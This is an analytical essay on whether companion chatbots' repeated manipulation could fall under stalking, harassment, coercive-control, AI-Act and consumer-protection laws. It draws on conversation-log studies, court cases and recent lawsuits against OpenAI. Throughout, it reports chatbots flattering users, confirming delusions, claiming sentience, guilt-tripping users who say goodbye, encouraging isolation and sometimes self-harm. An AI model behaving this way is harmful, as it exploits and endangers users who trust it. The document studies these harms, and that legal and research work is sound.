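Researchers can use conversation logs to see whether what chatbots can do to people in experiments happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week on Claude.ai, the consumer service of Anthropic, the AI company where the two lead authors worked. The study looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values.

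The severe forms were rare. The most common was a serious potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted such a belief appeared in 0.048%. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would still mean 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe problems of any of the three kinds were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%.

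The study also covers more than manipulation. Many of the users it describes asked the chatbot to write their messages to a partner or to declare who was right in a quarrel. Some later regretted sending the messages, but a chatbot that does what a user asks has not necessarily bypassed that user's judgment.

Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to judging each conversation by itself. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) follows individuals across conversations, but it covers only 19 people, all of whom reported psychological harm from a chatbot or had relatives who did. Their logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand.

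More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21% claimed or implied that the chatbot was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Users mentioned suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only slightly more than half of these cases, and it encouraged or assisted self-harm in about one in ten.

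These logs show that a sustained pattern towards one person does occur and can be extreme. They can't show how common it is, because the researchers looked for people who had come to harm. The researchers also had no comparison group. Many contented users may receive constant flattery too, and without their logs nobody can tell which messages were particular to the harmed users.

### How a pattern can arise without a plan

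Training a chatbot on users' approval can make it manipulative without anyone planning it. Developers collect people's ratings of replies, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the chatbot to score well. If people prefer replies that flatter them, the chatbot learns to flatter. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations flagged for moderate or severe problems. A rating model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, early ratings overstated how much people would like a warm chatbot a month later, and developers usually collect early ratings. Developers now also train on written principles, which may weaken this effect but does not remove it.

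Commercial testing can have a similar effect. If the company behind Nadia's app tries two versions of its chatbot and keeps whichever produces longer sessions, it may select the wistful goodbyes without reading a transcript. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of optimisation among the likely causes of harm, along with commercial incentives and training data that already contains the behaviour. It cites XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot whose makers explicitly optimised it for engagement. However, the paper offers hypotheses for others to test. The study of goodbyes examined the apps only from outside, so it could not establish whether a designer had asked for clinging replies, a character's creator had written them in, or the model had learned them from romantic fiction.

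The evidence that stored memory contributes to these effects is weak so far. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some chatbots access to earlier conversations and found no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people thought they were. The companion apps also used their goodbye tactics on people who had only just started using them. Memory may still help a chatbot target a manipulative message, for example by letting it mention Nadia's tiredness after parties at the right moment, but nobody seems to have tested that directly.

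Safeguards may also weaken as a conversation gets longer. A language model bases each reply on everything said so far, so hours of affectionate role-play can outweigh the instructions it started with. Moore and colleagues found that declarations of love and claims of sentience were much more frequent in longer conversations. Weakening safeguards could explain this, but it could equally be that such messages make conversations longer by keeping people talking.

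The user often contributes to the escalation. In most of the groups of conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined for distorted beliefs, the distortion grew worse as the conversation went on. The user voiced a suspicion, the chatbot confirmed it, and the user came back with a larger one. Stalking law usually deals with acts that one person directs at another, but here it would be hard to separate the chatbot's conduct from the user's. A company could still break the cycle by changing how the chatbot responds, even though it doesn't control what the user says.

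### What researchers have not measured

The published rates don't show how often one user meets a sustained pattern, because they count replies or conversations rather than people. In the PolyBuzz study, each of the 200 tests used a popular character picked at random, and 59% of the replies were manipulative. Every character might give manipulative replies a little more than half the time, in which case someone who says goodbye forty times would get about two dozen of them. Or 59% of the characters might do it every time and the rest never, so that some users would get forty and others none. The Claude.ai figures have the same problem, since 76,000 conversations a day could involve 76,000 people once each or far fewer people repeatedly.

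Researchers outside the companies can rarely check what these products do to users over many conversations. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes the scarcity of realistic data over time as a particular obstacle. To work around this, the study had users talk to their own companions once a week in a controlled setting, which helps to show how relationships form but leaves out conversations on the other six days.

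Lasting harm is harder still to establish. The two large randomised trials stopped after four weeks, and the year-long survey could not separate cause from effect. One of the 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues read died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, and several lawsuits allege similar harm, but such cases cannot show what would have happened without the product. It would be wrong to expose people to manipulation for a year to find out. A deployer could instead take a random half of its users, remove the messages that pressure them to stay when they say goodbye, and ask both halves a year later how they were and whom they had seen that week.

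## Could existing stalking or coercive-control offences reach an AI company?

Existing stalking and coercive-control offences probably could not reach an AI company, at least for a product like Nadia's companion chatbot. Even if she could prove that six weeks of messages had cut her off from her friends, an English prosecutor would have to show that the company had an intimate or family relationship with her to convict it of coercive control. The prosecutor would also have to show that the company knew or ought to have known what the messages would do. Harassment law is more promising because it requires no such relationship. In 2009 the Court of Appeal let a woman use it against a gas supplier whose computer kept sending her threats. But she had repeatedly asked the supplier to stop, whereas most chatbot users come back by choice.

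### Fitting the offences to a chatbot

*Invisible No More*, by McGlynn and colleagues, works through the English offences. It concludes that the company in Nadia's case could be liable only as the principal, meaning the one who commits the crime, because there is no human abuser for it to assist.

In principle, a company can be prosecuted for harassment, because "person" in a criminal statute normally includes a company. A district judge dismissed a harassment charge against Bank of Scotland on the ground that only an individual can commit the offence, but the High Court reversed that decision in *Kosar v Bank of Scotland Plc (T/A Halifax)* in 2011. Only the victim must be an individual.

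Repetition is the easiest element to prove, since thirty-one clinging replies to forty goodbyes are far more than any of these laws require. McGlynn and colleagues think that parts of section 76, the coercive-control offence, describe the conduct of some chatbots "quite neatly". One of those parts is the requirement of a serious effect on the victim. Government guidance counts social isolation, anxiety and depression as examples, and they believe chatbots have been shown to cause all three. That claim goes beyond the research, since neither of the large randomised trials established such harm. Nadia saw less of Priya, but she didn't feel the fear, alarm or distress that the offence requires. A user would be more likely to meet this requirement if a chatbot had terrified her by agreeing for weeks that her neighbours were spying on her.

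The relationship is a much bigger obstacle. McGlynn and colleagues consider an "intimate personal relationship" the only section 76 connection conceivable between a chatbot and its user, and they doubt that a court could, or should, call it personal or intimate. Even if a court did, the defendant would be the company, and Nadia isn't intimate with a business whose name she may not know, however close she feels to Theo. A prosecutor could reply that companion companies sell intimacy, since Replika, for instance, lets users choose whether their companion is a friend, sibling, mentor or romantic partner. That might embarrass the company in court, but it doesn't establish an intimate relationship between the company and the user.

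The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 has no such requirement. Its examples of stalking include contacting someone and monitoring their communications, both of which a companion app routinely does. But "stalking" fits poorly when the user keeps opening the app, and McGlynn and colleagues list it among the terms that don't suit conversations with a chatbot. Harassment is broader, but the conduct must still be oppressive, and Theo's messages were affectionate. A chatbot that sent a user forty sexual messages after she told it to stop would come much closer to harassment.

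Prosecutors in Scotland, New South Wales and the US federal courts would have a harder task, because their laws do not cover a company that merely ought to have known.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's?

Neither a chatbot nor a company has a mind that a court could examine for guilt, so courts use rules of attribution to decide whose acts and knowledge count as the company's own.

To convict a company under the identification doctrine, the traditional rule in criminal law, the prosecution must find an individual who committed the crime and was senior enough to be the company's "directing mind and will", usually a director or someone with similar authority. The leading case is *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972). A Tesco shop advertised a special offer on goods it was selling at the normal price, and the store manager had failed to check. The prosecution failed because Tesco had set up a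 proper system to prevent such offences, and the House of Lords treated the manager as another person rather than as Tesco itself.

This rule favours large companies. If the founder of a four-person start-up writes the instruction to make users feel guilty for leaving, the founder's knowledge counts as the company's. In a firm with thousands of employees, a product team may make the same decision several levels below the board. McGlynn and colleagues add that the rule does not cover harm caused by a company's culture or policies when no single senior person committed a crime.

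Their study covers the law up to 9 March 2026, and this part of it is now out of date. Since 29 June 2026, section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made an organisation guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. An earlier version of the rule covered only listed economic crimes such as fraud and false accounting, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a note by the law firm CMS. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. The head of a companion app could well qualify without sitting on the board. Section 250 contains no defence for a company that took reasonable precautions.

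But the manager must still commit the offence. Suppose the head of product reads a report showing that wistful goodbyes upset some users and lengthen their sessions, and orders the team to keep them. A prosecutor would have to prove that this manager, who has never heard of Nadia, harassed her through one decision that affected a million people. A court might treat the messages as the manager's own conduct, as it would if a stalker wrote a program to send his, but a stalker chooses a particular victim. And if one manager knew about the goodbyes while another knew about the distress, nothing in section 250 lets a prosecutor combine what they knew.

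Running the product from abroad would not give the company much protection. Section 250 has an exception for some offences where all the conduct takes place outside the UK, but a company that sends messages to a phone in Leeds would struggle to show that. It is less certain that anyone would prosecute. SMB's *Taxi for "directing mind and will"! A suitable vehicle has arrived* (2026), another law firm's note, warns that the attribution test is less straightforward than has been claimed and that prosecutions will depend heavily on public-interest factors.

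Vicarious liability, which is mainly a rule of civil law, makes a company liable for an employee's wrong even if the company had no guilty knowledge. William Majrowski sued the NHS trust he worked for over the way a superior had treated him. In 2006 the House of Lords held that an employer can be liable for damages when an employee's harassment is closely connected with the job. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reported at the time that this applies even if the employer neither caused the harassment nor failed to prevent it.

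Vicarious liability requires somebody else to have committed the wrong. Garden Court Chambers' bulletin *Issue 14* (2006) reports that in *Daniels v Commissioner of Police*, decided that year, the High Court required a claimant to show that at least one employee had taken part on at least two occasions, or that several had acted on a shared plan. A chatbot is not an employee and has no legal personality, so it cannot commit a wrong for which the company would be liable. For similar reasons, McGlynn and colleagues reject the few exceptions that allow vicarious liability in criminal law.

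A proposed crime of dangerous deployment would not require proof of a guilty mind. Prosecutors would have to prove a substantial risk that the chatbot would generate harmful content, including content that contributes to serious psychological harm. The company would then have to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps, such as testing the product before release. The maximum sentence would be five years. This would largely solve the attribution problem, but a company could be guilty because of what its chatbot might do in a single conversation.

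The gaps in the existing offences also limit what a regulator could do. Section 248 of the 2026 Act lets ministers extend duties in the Online Safety Act to AI services. They must report their progress to Parliament by the end of 2026 unless they produce draft regulations first. The power covers illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services for certain listed offences. Messages like Theo's probably don't amount to an offence, so the new duties would not apply to them.

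### The gas company and its computer

Lisa Ferguson moved her gas supply from British Gas to npower on 25 May 2006. In August British Gas billed her £236.40 for a period that ran into July. She returned the reminder with a note that the account was closed, and British Gas then sent a letter threatening to disconnect her gas. In October she paid a smaller bill for the weeks before she left, and British Gas confirmed that her account was paid in full. In November it billed her £253.31 for the months after she left.

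The letters continued until at least late January 2007. British Gas threatened to cut off her supply, take her to court and report her to credit agencies, which particularly worried her as a businesswoman. She phoned, wrote repeatedly, complained to the industry watchdog and wrote twice to the chairman. Sometimes British Gas apologised and promised that someone would deal with the matter, then sent another bill. She sued under the 1997 Act for £10,000, half for distress and half for lost time and expenses.

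British Gas asked the courts to strike out Ferguson's claim, meaning to dismiss it without a trial because it could not succeed. It argued, among other things, that she should not have taken the letters as seriously as letters from a person because a computer had generated them. The Court of Appeal rejected this in *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* (2009). Lord Justice Jacob said that "real people are responsible for programming and entering material into the computer", and that a real person had to read the threats. Ferguson's own letters had all been ignored, and she could not know whether the system would also carry out the threat to report her.

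British Gas also relied on the Tesco case to argue that Ferguson had to identify either a directing mind behind the letters or an employee for whose acts the company was vicariously liable. Jacob answered that the Tesco case concerned a different statute, which gave a defence to businesses that had taken proper precautions. The 1997 Act has no defence for accidental harassment, and he could think of no policy reason to excuse a big corporation for conduct that would make an individual liable.

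Jacob's next point, about knowledge, matters most for chatbots. In his view, a claimant need only set out the course of conduct and the communications between the two sides. The court then asks whether a reasonable person who knew all of this would consider it harassment. He thought it made no difference that one department sent the bills while another filed the complaints, because he doubted that the Act allows "a defence of incompetence". The company behind Nadia's app may hold her whole chat history on its servers. On Jacob's approach, the company could not excuse itself by saying that no employee had read the chats.

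Jacob called these views provisional because the lawyers had not fully argued the point. Lord Justice Lloyd was more cautious, and thought a court must first decide whether the conduct is the company's, and perhaps how senior the people involved must be, before it can settle what the reasonable person knows. The three judges decided only that Ferguson's claim was strong enough to go to trial. British Gas settled before trial for an undisclosed sum, according to Out-Law's *Debt collection can be harassment*, so no court found that it had harassed her.

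Lord Justice Sedley thought such cases should not be left to "hardy individuals" who risk their savings and homes by suing. He thought public authorities should take the main responsibility for bringing companies like this to court.

A similar claim succeeded a few years later. Bank of Scotland phoned a customer, Ms Roberts, 547 times in just over a year because she had slightly exceeded her overdraft limits. She repeatedly asked for the calls to stop, and the bank told her they would continue. The county court awarded her £7,500, and in 2013 the Court of Appeal dismissed the bank's appeal. In the judgment, quoted in the Information Rights and Wrongs legal blog post *Bank-bashing by the Court of Appeal*, the court accepted that it made sense to phone her at first, but saw no possible justification for continuing after she had given the same answer a few times. The court did not see the bank's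 state of mind as an obstacle to the claim, since the bank "must have been perfectly well aware" of its own calls. One judge added that the bank should change its systems instead of treating damages as a running cost.

Roberts is stronger authority than Ferguson because the claimant in Roberts won. But Bank of Scotland used human callers in that case, so only Ferguson deals with a company that blamed its computer. McGlynn and colleagues describe Ferguson as a potential precedent for automated outputs in general, though later courts would still have to confirm that.

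### Users who come back by choice

Ferguson and Roberts wanted the contact to stop, but Nadia opens the app herself and often sends it friendly goodnights. This is a particular problem under Jacob's test, because the reasonable person knows how the supposed victim responded. A litigation specialist told Out-Law it was important in Ferguson's case that she had "told British Gas so many times that the debt was disputed". McGlynn and colleagues expect that a chatbot company's state of mind would be difficult to prove in a harassment claim. If courts adopt Jacob's approach, claimants may also find it harder to show that the messages were harassment.

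A victim's choice to make contact doesn't always defeat a case. In *Martin Richard James v Crown Prosecution Service* (2009), a man abused a social services care manager who was returning his phone calls. The High Court held that this was a course of conduct even if the manager had chosen to speak to him. But the manager presumably called because the job required it, and didn't want the abuse. Nadia wanted both the conversation and the affection. Baroness Hale suggested in Majrowski's case that conduct might be harassment even if it caused no alarm or distress. That leaves some room for a case where the victim was content at the time, but treating flattery as harassment would still be a big step.

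Consent is also weaker for messages that arrive when the user is not using the app. Nadia had not opened the app for two days when she received the notification about being forgotten. She had agreed to notifications in general, perhaps by tapping a button on the first evening, but she had not started that conversation. If she turned notifications off and the company began emailing her the same messages, her position would be more like Ferguson's.

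The argument from choice is much weaker once a user objects. McGlynn and colleagues quote Replika users who complained of unwanted sexual advances. One had repeatedly told the chatbot that they weren't interested, and another had reported the problem to no effect. Roberts helps such users because the claimant was still the bank's customer when she refused its calls. Similarly, a user who keeps a companion chatbot does not thereby accept every message it sends, including sexual remarks.

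Such objections would be in the company's own records, so Jacob's reasonable person would know about them. But the company may not be looking for them. According to McGlynn and colleagues, Replika sorts messages into five categories (safe, unsafe, romantic, insult and self-harm), none of which is meant to catch a user's discomfort. The published safeguards of Replika and OpenAI also don't describe any way of detecting that a user has withdrawn consent. Some objections are ambiguous, since "stop" can be a line in a role-play, but a chatbot could ask what the user means. For sexual messages, users might also have a claim under the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits some kinds of unwanted conduct by service providers. They would need to prove only that the conduct had a degrading or hostile effect, not that the company intended it.

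A goodbye is a weaker signal than an objection. Someone who says goodnight wants to end a conversation and usually means to be back tomorrow. In the experiments, a clinging reply delayed people by a minute or so. No court would call that oppressive, and even thirty-one such replies might not be enough. McGlynn and colleagues compare chatbots that become more manipulative at the goodbye with abusive men, who are most dangerous when a woman tries to leave. The comparison is strained, because Theo can't physically pursue anyone. Closing the account is a much clearer signal. If the company then emailed Nadia every week in Theo's voice, ignoring her requests to stop, it would be behaving much as British Gas did.

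A child's decision to return to a chatbot deserves less weight than an adult's, but the criminal law fits children's cases poorly. McGlynn and colleagues see similarities between grooming and how some chatbots build trust with children. However, most child sexual offences apply only to a person aged 18 or over, and the offence of sexual communication with a child requires a purpose of sexual gratification, which a company does not have. The harassment offence has no minimum age for the victim, and a reasonable person who knew that a user was 13 would judge the same messages more severely. A company's general knowledge about children could also matter. Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat from under-18s in late 2025, citing concerns about how it affects teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A company that published such a statement but kept offering the feature to children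 would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Even when the user is a child, harassment may be the wrong description of a chatbot's messages. Adam Raine, an American teenager, took his own life after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In messages that McGlynn and colleagues quote, the chatbot called it "honestly wise to avoid opening up to your mom" about his pain, and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to stop him. Those messages read as sympathy, and he kept returning to the conversation. To apply the 1997 Act to a case like his, an English court would have to accept that messages can amount to harassment even when the recipient welcomes them.

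## How far do AI and consumer protection laws already cover repeated manipulation?

AI and consumer protection laws already cover some repeated manipulation. None of them requires an intimate relationship and most do not require a guilty mind, two requirements that would probably defeat a coercive-control charge. But most of these laws regulate a technique, a product feature or a claim about safety, rather than what one user experienced over several weeks. China's rules come closest to covering that.

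| Law | What it judges | Is harm required? | Does it protect adults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative techniques and their effect on behaviour | Yes: significant harm, actual or likely | Yes |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A commercial practice, including how persistent it is | No, but an aggressive practice must be likely to change a consumer's decision | Yes |
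| California SB 243 | Notices and safety procedures | Only if a user sues | Partly |
| New York's companion law | Notices and safety procedures | No | Yes |
| Washington HB 2225 | Notices, safety procedures and a list of manipulative techniques | No | Partly: the list protects only minors |
| China's measures on human-like AI | Design goals, outputs and users' dependence | No | Yes |
| UK Online Safety Act | Mainly illegal content and content harmful to children | Depends on the content | Mainly from illegal content |
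| Florida's consumer protection act | Unfair or deceptive practices | Usually injury, or a practice likely to mislead | Yes |

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. A regulator must show that the techniques appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and led them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. In Nadia's case, that might be her choice to stay home on Saturday night. The regulator must also show that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The ban covers anyone who puts such a system on the market or uses it, so the company behind her app could not avoid it by renting the model from another firm.

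The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices suggest that a regulator need not prove intent, although the word "purposefully" seems to require it. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a French university law clinic, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, interpret the guidelines in a joint report on companion chatbots. They read "purposefully" as referring to the product's intended use, and say the company must install safeguards that keep the product to that use. A company might therefore break the law even if no employee chose the chatbot's wistful goodbyes.

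The Act's preamble mentions harms "that may be accumulated over time", in a passage about exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The preamble isn't binding, but courts use it to interpret the articles. It lets a regulator add up the harm from many conversations, but it does not explain, as stalking laws try to, when those conversations form a single course of conduct. If Theo makes Nadia feel guilty in week three and belittles her friend in week five, a regulator could argue that the two techniques worked together, but would still have to connect them to a harmful decision.

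Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers accumulated harm but doubts it will prevent harm from prolonged conversations. A chatbot could reinforce someone's low mood for months through exchanges that each seem insignificant. Krook is mainly concerned with therapeutic chatbots, whose users may already be ill. The evidence Krook relies on is individual cases, such as that of a Belgian man who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to. These cases show how serious the harm can be, but we can't tell from them how often small exchanges build up to it.

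Significant harm is the hardest requirement to meet. The law clinic and BEUC find that psychological harm can qualify. They infer from the Commission's examples that a companion chatbot crosses the threshold when its manipulation creates dependency or addiction that could lead to self-harm or harm to others. They object that this permits manipulation up to a point, and want the Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as harms even without physical injury. The objection is fair, but a breach can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, which would be an excessive penalty for a minor harm such as getting people to bed ten minutes late.

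Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. According to SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, loneliness and grief are not on this list, although lonely people are among the most obvious customers for companion chatbots. Nadia was vulnerable because she was new in her city, so she would probably have to rely on the general ban.

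No known decision has applied Article 5 to a companion chatbot. Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million in May 2025, but for breaches of privacy law, including weak age checks.

### Persistence in European consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is in some ways better suited to repeated manipulation than the AI Act. It bans aggressive practices, which include using undue influence to impair a consumer's freedom of choice. To decide whether a practice is aggressive, courts must consider its "timing, location, nature or persistence", so they can take into account that a chatbot's clingy reply followed thirty others. Repetition isn't required, however, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that giving false information once to a single customer could be an unfair practice.

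The directive also bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by phone, email or other remote media, whether or not they change anyone's decision. If the company kept emailing Nadia in Theo's voice after she turned off notifications, she could rely on this ban as well as on harassment law. Messages inside an app that she opens herself are harder to describe as unwanted.

For those messages, a regulator would have to prove undue influence, meaning that the company exploited a position of power to pressure her. A companion company arguably has that power, because it knows a great deal about its users and speaks through a character they may love. But in 2019 the Court of Justice described undue influence as pressure that forces the consumer's will. It would be hard to show that a sad goodbye that delays someone by a minute does that.

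The practice must also affect a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy, pay for or keep a product. That could exclude most of what happened to Nadia, since seeing less of Priya isn't a decision about a product. The Commission interprets the term more broadly in its 2021 guidance, where a decision to keep using an online service can count. The extra minutes Nadia stayed after each goodnight would then be legally relevant, though the loss of her friendship with Priya still might not be.

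SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC criticise the directive for judging most practices by their effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and makes rational choices. They argue that this test ignores the imbalance of power between a platform and its users. But the directive has a different standard for practices directed at an identifiable group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. The 2021 guidance adds that vulnerability can depend on a person's situation, so Nadia's loneliness might count under the directive even if it does not under the AI Act.

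The clinic and BEUC also think the directive is too weak against manipulative design. They want a planned EU law, the Digital Fairness Act, to ban addictive features and exploitative personalisation. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the end of that year. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so the Act is unlikely to take effect soon. A ban on addictive features would still target individual features rather than a course of conduct, though a regulator would probably need evidence from many sessions to show that a feature was addictive.

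### American state laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, followed by California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both define a companion partly by its ability to maintain a relationship across conversations, but the duties they impose have little to do with what happens over the course of that relationship.

Both laws require companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human, including one every three hours during a long conversation. In California, a company must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. When it knows a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

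These rules would do little for Nadia. She talks to Theo for perhaps half an hour each evening, so she would never see the three-hour reminder. She also already knows that Theo is software. Krook argues that such notices don't stop people from forming a close connection with a chatbot, and cites growing evidence that they can even deepen trust in it.

An earlier version of SB 243 came closer to addressing patterns of conduct. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. The remaining requirements are easier for companies to follow and for courts to apply because anyone can check whether a notice appeared. California users injured by a violation can sue, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

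Washington's HB 2225, passed in 2026 and effective in January 2027, goes further. It requires companies to take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques towards minors. Its examples include simulated loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave, excessive praise intended to prolong use, and messages that promote isolation from family or friends. Several of Theo's messages could match these examples if Nadia were a minor, but she is 26. A regulator could test for most of these techniques in one conversation, as De Freitas and colleagues did with goodbyes. The law is therefore better suited to finding product-wide patterns than to addressing mild influence that becomes harmful only through repetition. Oregon passed a similar law the same year.

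Protecting minors depends on knowing which users are minors. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested three companion chatbots over several weeks in December 2025 and January 2026. Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI refused to open an account when a tester gave an age below their limits. Both then accepted the same email address with an older age, although the tester first had to clear the browser's data for Character.AI. Replika blocked the address.

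No known federal statute sets rules for companion chatbots. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, proposed to ban AI companions for minors. Congress could also override, or pre-empt, state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for legislation to pre-empt them, but proposed to exempt state laws on child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but if Congress followed that plan, rules that protect only minors would be more likely to survive than a duty that covered adults like Nadia.

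### China's rules on dependence

China's final measures on human-like interactive AI services, issued in April 2026 and in effect since 15 July, prohibit emotional manipulation. They also bar providers from designing services to make users dependent or to replace their social lives. Under the official draft of December 2025, providers would have to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. They would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave an AI companion without obstruction.

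A provider cannot judge dependence from one message, so this approach requires it to look at a user's history. In that respect it is the nearest existing model for a pattern-based duty. However, it focuses more on the user's condition than on the company's conduct. Nadia might become dependent on a chatbot that did nothing manipulative because Priya had moved abroad, while a manipulative chatbot might leave a more sociable user unharmed. Coercive-control laws require controlling behaviour as well as its actual or likely effects. If a duty didn't link the user's dependence to the company's behaviour, a company might have to restrict lonely people's access to something that was helping them. The draft also requires close monitoring of people's feelings, which intrudes on their privacy.

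### The gap in British law

The UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users encounter each other's content, search engines and pornography sites. In 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, explained that some chatbots are covered, for example because users can share the characters they create. A companion chatbot that only talks with users one-on-one and does not search the web can fall outside most of the Act. Two apps could therefore send the same wistful goodbye message but have different duties because only one lets users share characters.

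The Act does recognise that harm can build up when someone repeatedly encounters the same kind of content. But its main duties concern illegal content and content harmful to children, and Theo's messages to an adult are neither. Ministers' new power to extend the Act to AI services probably does not cover those messages either.

British consumer law may be more useful. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 kept the ban on aggressive practices that the UK had adopted from EU law. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company broke consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The regulator doesn't need to wait for a user to sue, but it would still have to prove that the company used undue influence and that this affected a transactional decision. It has no known case against a companion chatbot.

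### How Florida turns engagement into a consumer claim

The fullest attempt to apply consumer law to long conversations is Florida's case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, relies mainly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. It also includes claims for negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

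Florida's argument relies on several features of ChatGPT together. Since 2024, a memory feature has let ChatGPT refer to past conversations, which the state says draws users in and simulates a personal connection. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users, and that its first-person language and imitation of emotion encourage them to confide in it. ChatGPT also prolongs conversations by suggesting new directions for them. The state alleges that OpenAI profits from these features through subscriptions, training data and a higher market value.

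In its complaint, the state then alleges that these facts amount to unfair practices. These include offering a product with features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" and offering one that falsely represents itself as having human emotions to earn users' trust and keep them engaged. The state also alleges that ChatGPT's human manner is deceptive, for which it must prove that this manner would likely mislead a reasonable consumer.

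Such a practice is close to a product-wide pattern. Florida does not have to prove a separate course of conduct towards each user, and it uses individual stories to show how the features work together. In one, Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school, spent weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. It persuaded him that he had made a world-changing discovery, and he bought a subscription after it told him he needed one to continue. When he asked whether it was role-playing, it said it was not. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that 86% of ChatGPT's messages agreed with Brooks and 91% flattered him.

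Florida gives no comparable figures for users who came to no harm, so those percentages can't show that constant agreement caused the delusion. The complaint also overstates some research. It cites the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT to support the claim that teenagers are becoming dependent on chatbots, but that trial could not show that heavy use caused dependence.

Florida does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to harm anyone. To get a civil penalty, it only has to show that the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, a standard close to the one in English harassment law. This helps the state if the harmful behavior emerged from training. OpenAI has admitted that GPT-4o, the model Brooks used, "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission is evidence of how the model behaved, but it doesn't establish Florida's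 stronger claim that OpenAI designed it to manipulate people.

The user's freedom to leave is still a problem for the state. One test of unfairness, which Florida relies on, is whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury. The Florida Attorney General argues that they could not, because OpenAI does nothing to make the public aware of the dangers. A prominent warning from OpenAI would weaken that argument, even if ChatGPT behaved exactly as before. But a warning at first use might not help someone whose judgment had changed after six weeks of use.

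### The other suits and OpenAI's answer

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that each state filed in its own courts, but that they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users, increases engagement and builds dependency.

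A case about false safety claims is easier to prove than one about manipulation, because a court can compare what the company promised with what the product did. But it offers less protection, because a company that honestly advertised its chatbot as flattering and hard to leave would have a good defence to the deception claim. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the allegations resemble those against Meta, which reached a settlement in August. But the settlement gives the courts in these cases no ruling that engaging design is unfair.

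Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states are seeking penalties, damages and orders to modify how ChatGPT operates. Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026) describes a more specific request from Florida, a motion on 28 September for a temporary order that would, among other things, stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. A judge granting that request would have to distinguish manipulative follow-ups from useful ones, since "Don't go yet" and "would you like the recipe for four people?" both prolong a conversation.

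OpenAI says it already protects users. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "no system can be perfect" and that its age-specific protections lead the industry. The company mentions parental controls, break reminders and models adapted to a user's age, and wants states to develop policies for the whole AI industry instead of for one company. The reminders address long sessions, but the statement doesn't answer the charge that ChatGPT's replies are designed to keep people talking.

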